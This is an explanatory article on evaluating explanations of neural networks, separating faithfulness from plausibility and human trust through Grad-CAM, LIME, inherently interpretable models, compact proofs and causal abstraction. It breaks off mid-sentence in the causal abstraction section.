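# Faithfulness and Human Trust as Separate Goals for Explanations of Neural Networks

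## Two questions to ask of an explanation

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products and sends the sums to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps over a large set of examples until the network's outputs are close to those given in the examples.

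The finished network may work very well, but it comes without a description of how it works. Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the inside of a language model as "just a bunch of numbers" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the company's researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

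This is awkward for anyone who has to act on an output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give several cases. A clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer wants to find the misleading feature behind an error and remove it. A lender in the United States who refuses someone a loan must by law tell that person the "principal reasons", even when a machine learning model contributed to the refusal.

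### What explanations look like

An explanation, in the broad sense used here, is anything offered to a person as an account of why a network gives its outputs. For images, it is often a heatmap (or saliency map), which marks the parts of the input said to matter for the output. Explanations for text can highlight words in the same way.

A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a handful of if-then rules, built to imitate the network and shown in its place. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, class surrogates as "function-based" explanations because a person can give one an input and get a prediction, which a heatmap alone does not allow. Their survey also covers explanations by example, which present a few representative cases from the data.

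Some researchers diagram the network's internal parts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, using a method called circuit tracing.

Language models can also explain themselves through written reasoning, the text a model produces before or after its answer as an account of how it got there. Text that comes before the answer is also called a chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) shows three forms of explanation for one fact-checking claim: highlights on words such as "Rodney", "California" and "USA"; a free-text rationale; and a chain of thought that leads to the verdict. A reader could easily find the rationale most helpful without knowing which of the three best matches the computation that produced the verdict.

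### A refused loan

In a hypothetical version of the earlier lender example, a bank's network refuses a loan to an applicant from a poor district, and the score depends almost entirely on postal code. The bank tells the applicant by letter that the reason is too much debt for their income.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. The letter is not faithful, since debt had almost no effect on the refusal. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Debt is the sort of reason people expect from a bank, so the letter is plausible.

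Suppose the bank turns the letter into a rule (refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of yearly income) and runs both the rule and the network on 1,000 old applications. Their decisions match on 930. Output agreement is the share of inputs on which an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the network's output, so here it is 93 percent. It can be that high because people with heavy debts in this town mostly live in the poor district. But output agreement is a weaker property than matching the network's internal steps, and an applicant who believes the letter, pays off the debts and applies again will still be refused.

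Trust is a person's willingness to accept or recommend a network or its answer, and researchers measure it by ratings or by choices. A loan officer who is persuaded by the letter and signs the refusal shows trust. Trust is appropriate when it follows quality, so that the officer upholds the refusals that were right and overturns the ones that were wrong. A letter that named the postal code would be faithful, but it would probably make the officer trust the network less. Whether that loss of trust is good depends on whether the network has been turning away people who would have repaid.

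Faithfulness concerns the explanation, not the quality of the decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model may give a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects how it reached that answer. Such an explanation is close to ideal for someone looking for errors.

### Description and persuasion

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) draws a similar distinction from the point of view of the explanation's designer. A descriptive explanation stays as close to the network as its format permits. If the format is decision trees of limited depth, for example, the descriptive explanation is the tree with the smallest error against the network's own outputs. This test is a form of output agreement, so the loan rule would pass it. A persuasive explanation gives up some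 of this closeness to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or habits of thought.

Persuasion in this sense need not be dishonest. Herman counts ordinary simplification as a persuasive step, as when a researcher fits a decision tree 40 levels deep, finds that nobody can read it, and cuts everything below level 10. The worry is about judging the result with user studies, because people tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, an explanation will eventually score better by matching the user's mistake, even as it becomes less faithful to the network. Publication makes this worse because journals and conferences favor the methods that score best with users, and other researchers build on published methods.

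One of Herman's remedies is to do the work in two steps, first the most accurate explanation the format allows and only then the changes that make it easier to take in. Each step can then have its own test. The other is to write the reader's expectations openly into the quantity that the explanation method minimizes, by adding a term such as

$$C_{user} \sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

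For each input, the term is the squared difference between what the user expects and what the explanation predicts. The weight C, between 0 and 1, represents how much the user trusts their own judgment over the explanation. The explanation is still biased towards the user, but a designer can see the bias and reduce it. Herman admits that collecting information about what users know takes a lot of resources and that any trait left out of the formula will continue to bias the result. This is a position paper without experiments, so it gives good reasons to expect the bias but doesn't estimate its size.

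Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the two terms that most later work uses. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". Their example is a text generator that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. This training favors text that people find convincing but doesn't guarantee that the text has anything to do with the model's decision. If a judge reads such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes it gives the model's actual reasons, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

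Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that using output agreement, which they call "fidelity", as a test of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Half of this assumption is fairly safe: if a rule and a network give different answers, the rule cannot be a full account of the network. The loan rule is a counterexample to the other half, that models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning. Shanklin and colleagues and Subhash and colleagues use "fidelity" more broadly, to mean faithfulness in general.

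Jacovi and Goldberg's most useful advice for evaluators is to keep human judgment out of faithfulness tests. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either, as they illustrate with a fictional system that produces heatmaps over text. When the model's answer is right, the heatmap marks random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Users quickly find the heatmaps that mark content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. They gain appropriate trust from heatmaps that contain no information about which words mattered to the model.

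That example is deliberately extreme, but experiments also show that the two qualities need not improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports tests of training methods that use explanations to steer a network away from misleading shortcuts in its data. Some of the methods improved the plausibility of the explanations much more consistently than their faithfulness. Another could make the network more robust against the shortcut while the faithfulness score of its explanations fell.

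### Grad-CAM: one paper, two measurements

The clearest early example of a study that measured both goals comes from image recognition. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016; revised 2019) introduced a way of making heatmaps and tested it separately on people and on the network.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small pattern detectors across it. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges. Grad-CAM starts at the last convolutional layer because the patterns there are closer to parts of objects and the grid still preserves their rough positions.

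Say the question is why the network gave a picture the label "tiger cat". Grad-CAM takes the score for that label and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map, that is, how much the score would change if the number in the cell rose slightly. It averages these gradients over each map to get a single importance weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

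Here y is the score for class c, A is the k-th feature map, and Z is the number of cells in it. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets every negative value to zero, because the aim is to show only what counts in favor of the label:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks studied, which a program stretches over the photograph as a colored overlay. The overlay marks the cat when the label is "cat" and the dog for "dog", but it is too blurry to show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat.

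An older method, Guided Backpropagation, computes gradients back to the individual pixels and discards negative gradients along the way. This gives crisp outlines, including whiskers and stripes, but the pictures for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation picture. The coarse Grad-CAM map determines where detail appears, and Guided Backpropagation supplies the detail. In the tiger cat example, the combined picture shows the cat's stripes without the dog.

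Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether people could interpret the visualizations. They took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a visualization for one kind, and asked 43 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which kind it depicted. The workers answered correctly 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which is no better than guessing.

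The trust test compared two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 is more accurate, scoring 79.09 out of 100 on a standard measure, against 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers could not identify the better network from its predictions. The 54 workers saw the predicted label and a visualization from each network, with the order of the networks varied, and rated which network seemed more reliable. Ratings ran from -2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable and 0 meant no difference. The average rating was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

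Both kinds of picture led people to favour the more accurate network, and Guided Grad-CAM did so more strongly. The extra 0.27 is small on a scale four points wide, and the paper gives no margin of error for either average. The choice of images is a larger limitation. Appropriate trust includes rejecting wrong answers, but the test used only images on which both networks were right. It therefore shows that people could pick the better of two networks in those cases, but not that they could notice when a network was wrong. It also cannot rule out that VGG-16 simply produces tidier pictures and that the workers rewarded tidiness, much as the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional example rewarded content words.

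The researchers measured faithfulness without human subjects, using occlusion maps as the reference. To make an occlusion map, they masked one patch of the image, ran the network again, recorded how much the score for the label changed, and repeated this across the image. If masking a patch changed the score a lot, the network's output depended on that patch. They then computed the rank correlation between each heatmap and the occlusion map for the same image, which compares how the two maps order locations from most to least important. It is 1 if the orderings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one reverses the other. Averaged over 2,510 images, Guided Grad-CAM reached 0.261 and Guided Backpropagation 0.168. Plain Grad-CAM, which doesn't show fine detail such as stripes and whiskers, reached 0.254, so that detail added almost nothing on this measure.

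| Measure | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Workers naming the right object | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Reliability rating in favor of VGG-16 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Rank correlation with occlusion maps | 0.168 | 0.261 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. The correlations support that conclusion on this one measure, but all of them are low. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of the variation in one ordering that the other accounts for. That share is about 7 percent for the correlation of 0.261 and about 3 percent for Guided Backpropagation. Anyone who used the bright areas of a Guided Grad-CAM picture to judge which patches the score depends on would do better than chance, but not by much.

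The shortfall may be partly due to the measure itself. A masked image is unlike any image in the network's training data, so its score can move for reasons unrelated to the missing patch. Occlusion also misses duplicated evidence. If a photograph contains two dogs, hiding either one may barely lower the score for "dog", although the network responds to both. Tests of faithfulness can also conflict. For the same photograph, a heatmap that marks only one dog does well if the test deletes everything outside the marked part, but badly if the test deletes only the marked part. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures, including these two, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Researchers have since added randomization tests, which scramble a network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes.

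The trust test compared only two methods, which is too few to show that more faithful visualizations earn more trust. The paper also does not report whether the individual heatmaps that agreed best with occlusion were the ones that swayed the workers. However, Guided Grad-CAM came out ahead on all three measures in the table, which casts doubt on the paper's general statement that a more faithful visualization is typically less interpretable (with the entire network as the limiting case of a fully faithful explanation).

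The paper also describes a case in which a good heatmap should lower trust. The researchers trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. The network did well on further images from the same source but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a gender-balanced test set. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78 percent of the doctor images showed men and 93 percent of the nurse images showed women. A heatmap designed only to win users' trust would have highlighted the stethoscope, and the researchers might not have fixed the bias. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent. The gain is consistent with the heatmaps, but it is weak evidence that they were faithful, since balancing such a lopsided training set would probably have raised accuracy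 whatever they had shown.

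## Why a model is a perfect explanation of itself and rarely a useful one

Even the best heatmaps in the Grad-CAM study agreed only weakly with the occlusion maps. A perfectly faithful explanation is easy to provide, however, because the network itself is one. It consists of every weight and the list of operations that turn an input into an output. For any photograph, these produce exactly the network's label and every intermediate number. No heatmap, rule or diagram can be more accurate, so if faithfulness were the only criterion, the network would be the best possible explanation of itself and nobody would have a reason to develop another.

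A loan officer who wonders whether an applicant's postal code decided the case learns nothing from being handed the whole model, because it is the same set of numbers that prompted the question. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they introduce their occlusion test. They note that a completely faithful explanation would have to describe the whole network, and that nobody can interpret such a description of a deep network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu's 2020 doctoral thesis at Oxford, makes the same point: writing out every function that a network applies to an input would explain any prediction, but in a form no human could use.

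VGG-16, a network from the Grad-CAM trust test, has about 138 million weights in its standard version. Someone who read one weight per second, day and night, would finish in a little over four years. Following the roughly 15 billion multiplications the network performs on a single photograph would take close to five centuries at the same rate, because the network reuses its pattern detectors all over the image. VGG-16 dates from 2014, and current language models are far larger.

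A model's weights are hard to interpret as well as too numerous to read. Even a reader who spent five centuries learning the value of every weight would not know whether stripes matter for "tiger cat", because no single weight represents stripes.

One could define "explanation" to exclude a list of weights. That may be sensible, but it requires that a person be able to understand the explanation, which faithfulness does not. The definition therefore concedes that faithfulness alone is not enough. The weights are still valuable as raw material, because researchers need access to them to compute gradients or to scramble them when testing a heatmap.

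The same problem comes up with much smaller explanations. Suppose a model gives the review "The movie was very good" four stars out of five. One common kind of explanation is a list of words that are enough for the model to reach the same rating. The whole sentence always passes that test, so Camburu also requires that no smaller part of the list be enough. This can shorten the list to "very" and "good". But if the model needs every word, the list is still the whole sentence, which is correct but uninformative.

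### LIME and the price of complexity

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote both requirements into one formula. Their method, LIME, explains a single prediction with a surrogate model that only has to imitate the original near the input in question. They accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and they settle for faithfulness in the neighborhood. The explanation of the prediction for an input x is

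$$\text{explanation}(x) = \operatorname{argmin}_{g \in G} \left[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\right]$$

Here f is the original model and G is the class of candidate explanations, such as all linear models or all decision trees. L measures how much a candidate g disagrees with f, and π weights each test input by how close it is to x. Ω measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of words with a nonzero weight in a linear model. "Argmin" means the method picks the candidate with the smallest total of L and Ω.

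For a piece of text, LIME deletes random selections of words, runs the model on each shortened version and records the outputs. It then looks for a linear model, which assigns a number to each word and adds up the numbers of the words present, that comes close to those outputs. The disagreement is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2$$

where z is a shortened text and z' is the matching list of ones and zeros that records which words remain. In this version the complexity term is a strict limit. It is zero for explanations with up to K words and infinite for longer ones.

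Without the penalty Ω, a copy of the model is always an optimal explanation of the model, provided that G allows copies. A copy here is a procedure that rebuilds the shortened text from the ones and zeros and then runs f on it. Its total disagreement with f is exactly zero. No candidate can do better, because every term in the sum is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the total can't be negative.

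A table that only stores the recorded output for each shortened text ties with the copy at a total of zero, although it shares none of the model's internal steps. LIME's disagreement term has the same weakness because it also compares only outputs, within a neighborhood of the input.

In practice, LIME prevents an explanation from copying the model by admitting only linear models and limiting the number of words they use. The word limit is necessary because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown. But some models are so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear model is faithful there. A list of important patches also can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone covers the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest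 measuring how much the explanation still disagrees with the model and showing this to the user, which seems a minimum requirement for any surrogate.

An example from the LIME paper shows what a reader can gain from an incomplete explanation. A classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 percent of the messages kept out of training. LIME's short list for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belong to the Atheism class. The full description of the classifier also contained this flaw, but hardly anyone would have found it there.

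### A network with three inputs

A very small network can show the trade-off exactly. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Three of the eight possible input combinations give a 1.

Consider three rules as explanations. "Always 0" is wrong on the three inputs that give a 1, and it uses no conditions. The rule "a", which outputs whatever a is, goes wrong only when a is 1 and both b and c are 0. It uses one condition. The rule "a and (b or c)" is never wrong and uses three. Let the score of a rule be its error rate plus a penalty λ for each condition, with lower scores being better:

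| Rule | Errors out of 8 | Conditions | Score | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 3 | 0 | 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.375 | **0.375** |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1/8 + λ | 0.175 | **0.225** | 0.425 |
| a and (b or c) | 0 | 3 | 3λ | **0.150** | 0.300 | 0.900 |

The exact rule is best when λ is below 1/16, because 3λ is then less than 1/8 + λ. The rule "a" is best between 1/16 and 1/4, and "always 0" is best above 1/4, where 3/8 is less than 1/8 + λ. At λ = 0 the exact rule ties with a full copy of the network, since neither makes errors and length is not penalized.

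The network's output depends on all three inputs, so every rule with one or two conditions must be wrong at least once. The rule "a" is wrong only once and has a single condition, so no other rule with one or two conditions does better. For example, "a and b" is also wrong once but has one more condition, so we can reject it without choosing λ.

Choosing between "a" and the exact rule requires a value for λ, which depends on what the reader wants to do and how much complexity the reader can handle, not on the network. The choice also depends on which inputs occur. The calculation counts all eight inputs equally, but if the case where "a" fails made up only 1 in 100 real inputs, the error rate of "a" would be 0.01 and the exact rule would be the better choice only for λ below 0.005. An applicant who is that case might well prefer a different weighting.

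### Must a simplification be wrong somewhere?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They write that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle it will differ from the reasoning on some inputs. The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

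Counting supports part of this. With three inputs of 0 or 1, there are 256 possible functions, because each of the eight input combinations can lead to either output. Only eight rules use at most one condition: "always 0", "always 1", and each input or its opposite. The other 248 functions have no exact rule that short. The imbalance grows rapidly with the number of inputs, so a function picked at random almost certainly has no short exact description.

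But we can't draw conclusions about a particular function from this argument, and training does not pick functions at random. The formula "a and (b or c)" simplifies its network and matches it on all eight inputs. When a network has learned something regular, a description can be much shorter than the weights and still have no output error.

Information does get lost in the process, and it matters what kind. At least three different networks compute this function:

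- A single unit multiplies a by 2 and b and c by 1, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the sum is above 2.5.
- A two-step network computes "b or c" in one unit and combines the result with a in another.
- A network with two detectors has one unit for "a and b" and one for "a and c", and outputs 1 if either is active.

The rule matches the outputs of each of them 100 percent of the time. It correctly describes the internal steps of only the two-step network, because the others never compute "b or c". As a summary of the outputs, the rule is accurate, though it leaves out internal detail. It would be wrong as a description of how the single unit works, and you could detect that error only by examining the internal states.

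Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about reasoning as well as outputs, so the exact rule does not refute everything they say, but it does show that an explanation can lose information without being wrong. Their practical advice still holds. They want researchers to stop disproving methods with single counterexamples and instead measure degrees of faithfulness, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. An explanation method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

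The simplifications used for large language models do differ from the models, and the difference can be substantial. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied replacement networks, which are trained to stand in for parts of a language model. A common type, the sparse autoencoder, converts the internal numbers at one layer into a short list of active features, each with a readable label, and then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Ladner and Althoff called a replacement δ-equivalent to the model if no reconstructed number is off by more than δ for any input in a neighborhood around a sentence, including versions of the sentence with synonyms swapped in.

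The researchers bounded the smallest possible δ from both sides. A search for bad inputs gave a lower bound on the error, and a formal verification program proved an upper bound. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they found a substantial gap at every layer. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the growth isn't just a result of the verifier overestimating the error. They consider the later layers arguably too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully.

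They then retrained one of these replacements, at layer 6, with the verification built into the training. The proven maximum error fell by about 90 percent, and the number of active features fell by 81 percent, to an average of 13.9. Since the explanation became both shorter and more accurate, the original replacement, like "a and b" in the small example, must have had complexity that did not improve its accuracy. Designers can often make an explanation both shorter and more accurate before they have to trade one for the other.

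The labels were still unstable. The researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features for a sentence would stay among the most active under synonym changes. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next word for 21 percent of the sentences when a single word is replaced by a synonym. If they are right, the unstable labels reflect an unstable model, and a faithful explanation should show that instability.

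### Models small enough to read

The objections to using a network as its own explanation all depend on its size. A list of four if-then rules is also a perfect explanation of itself, and anyone can read it. For an inherently interpretable model like this, the explanation is the model itself, which Subhash and colleagues write as E(f) = f.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in places. If it matched the original completely, it would equal the original, and no one would need the original. For decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, she would rather use a readable model from the start. One of her examples is a short set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an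 arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

The exact rule for the three-input network is an exception to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, but it supports her conclusion. Anyone who has found a three-condition rule with no errors has little reason to keep running the network. But such a rule may not exist. Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something, such as age or number of offenses. Nobody has a list of rules that recognizes cats in photographs. Rudin points to image networks that justify a label by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts of training images, but these comparisons rest on a large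 convolutional network, which is as hard to interpret as any other.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model's explanations are faithful because the model is called "inherently interpretable". Many researchers considered attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language network draws on each word, to be a built-in explanation of the model until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations from such models to pass the same faithfulness tests as any others.

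Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) offers a stricter criterion, simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By this standard, the type of model matters less than its size. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A person could easily work through the single unit with weights 2, 1 and 1, but would need about five centuries to work through VGG-16.

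Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people are better off with a model they can simulate in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the main task, people estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's internals, so they could follow how it reached each price, while others saw only the price. The models were otherwise functionally identical, so any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

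Participants who saw the internals of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, as one would expect from Lipton's criterion. But they did not follow the model's estimates more closely than other participants. And when the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, they were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who saw only the estimated price. The researchers suspect information overload, with participants paying less attention to the apartment's unusual features because they were busy with the numbers. When the researchers pointed out those features in the last experiment, the disadvantage largely disappeared.

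This result suggests that faithfulness and readability together are not enough to produce appropriate trust. The display was completely faithful, since it was the model itself, and it was small enough to work through by hand. It helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at rejecting its errors. However, the participants were laypeople recruited online, and a professional appraiser might use the same display differently.

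### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Counting conditions works for short rules but not for an account of a whole network's mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure how much such an account compresses the network. They use the account to prove that the network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs, and measure the proof's length.

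Anyone can write one such proof without understanding the network, by running it on every possible input and counting the right answers. The result is exact, but the proof is as long as it can sensibly be, and it explains no more than the network does when used as its own explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a follow-up on networks trained to do a simple kind of arithmetic, calls checking a component on every input a null interpretation, which provides no understanding of how the component works.

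Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average the networks were right on 99.92 percent of inputs, so the description "outputs the largest of the four numbers" has that same output agreement with a typical network. Checking this on every input takes 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 runs of the network, or almost 16.8 million. The researchers chose four numbers because this was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every input.

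The researchers then worked out how the network finds the largest number. It gives each number in the sequence about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

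Each piece of this knowledge permits a shorter proof. The network has separate paths for choosing a number, for copying it, and for a direct contribution from the last number in the sequence. Gross and colleagues use this structure to show that if the network is right on certain simplified sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences related to them. Most of the 16.8 million cases then don't need to be checked. Even shorter proofs use the attention pattern to avoid checking small numbers one by one, or replace the full table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. Each proof assumes the worst case for anything the account leaves out.

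| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Use the separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their strongest pattern | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how much of the mechanism a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of values we would still have to observe to describe the network fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. A proof that runs the network on every input leaves about a billion such values, 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences.

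Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and left fewer dimensions unexplained. The table has one small exception, where the last proof takes more operations than the one above it. Understanding the network also improved the guarantee for proofs of similar length. One trick splits a quantity into an average and a small remainder, which works because the researchers know which parts of the network barely vary. Without this trick, the guarantee drops from 70.2 to 34.9 percent for roughly the same number of operations.

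A guarantee of 70.2 percent accuracy is weak for a network that is right 99.92 percent of the time, but it is true because it is only a lower bound. Leaving out detail weakened the guarantee without introducing error, which is possible only because the proof uses the worst case for everything it omits. Heatmaps and surrogate models usually have no such safeguard.

The guarantee should also be tighter when the explanation behind the proof is more faithful. Proofs that keep only the strongest attention pattern, for example, should do best on networks where that pattern dominates. Gross and colleagues compared the strengths of the strongest and second strongest patterns in each network and found tighter guarantees where the gap was larger. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio of the two strengths accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee. They call the evidence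 suggestive, and it comes from one task and one kind of network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless treats compact proofs as a general test of explanations, because a single procedure measures both accuracy, by the tightness of the guarantee, and simplicity, by the length of the proof.

The method's main weakness is that its proofs must allow for the worst way small errors could combine. When the researchers simplified three of the network's weight tables separately, each simplification was nearly right, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues speculate that there may often be no short, readable reason why errors in a network don't add up.

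Later work has made progress on small networks and run into the same problem on larger ones. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed account of how a network performs certain algebraic operations gives a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which summarizes that result, tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. Its starting point is a crosscoder, a replacement network that describes the internal numbers at many layers with one shared list of features. The error of this description at layer l obeys

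$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where K is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference in its input and t is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer could double a difference, ten layers would multiply an early error by 1,024.

The resulting guarantees still establish nothing about whole networks, but they are informative within a single layer. Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same unit, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlap. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 60 percent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 percent in a standard crosscoder. These experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits? (2026)* notes that methods based on proof and verification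 generally still work only on small models.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the original compact proofs project, expects this to remain so. When the paper came out, ARC described provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term and the project as a step towards alternatives. ARC now pursues estimates of a network's behavior based on its structure. These estimates don't require certainty, so they can assume that errors cancel, as they usually do. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which ARC supported, does this for one simple type of network, predicting its average error with less computation than running it on sample inputs. However, the networks have random weights, so they have not learned any mechanism to explain.

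## Leaving out detail while staying true to the model

Compact proofs stay true because they rest on worst-case assumptions about everything they leave out. Most explanations lack this guarantee, so an evaluator needs another way to tell whether an omission has made an explanation false.

The full record of a network's calculation on one input is no more useful to a reader than the list of its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.) The record amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output, but it gives the reader no way to predict the output for another input.

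A short description is easier to understand when it captures a regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an idealized pendulum, where one equation and a starting position reproduce every past observation and predict the later ones. A reader can keep a few variables in mind and apply them to new cases. Shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original but no easier to understand.

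The variables also have to be relevant to the reader's question. The refused loan applicant needs a variable for postal code but not most of the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail depends on what the reader wants to do. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a network, but guaranteeing the behavior of a safety-critical system requires a more detailed one.

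An abstraction here is a description with fewer variables than the network, together with a stated rule for which internal states count as which value of each variable. Without this rule, nobody could test a claim such as "the network processes the postal code first", because nobody would know which internal states to examine.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of when a readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as a "high-level causal explanation" consistent with the network's low-level causal structure.

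The theory treats both the algorithm and the network as sets of quantities, where each quantity gets its value from earlier ones and an experimenter can force a quantity to take a different value. A map translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every state of the algorithm corresponds to some state of the network, and if forcing a change in the network has the effect that the algorithm predicts for the matching change.

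In practice, researchers usually take the forced values from another input, which they call an interchange intervention. The condition is then

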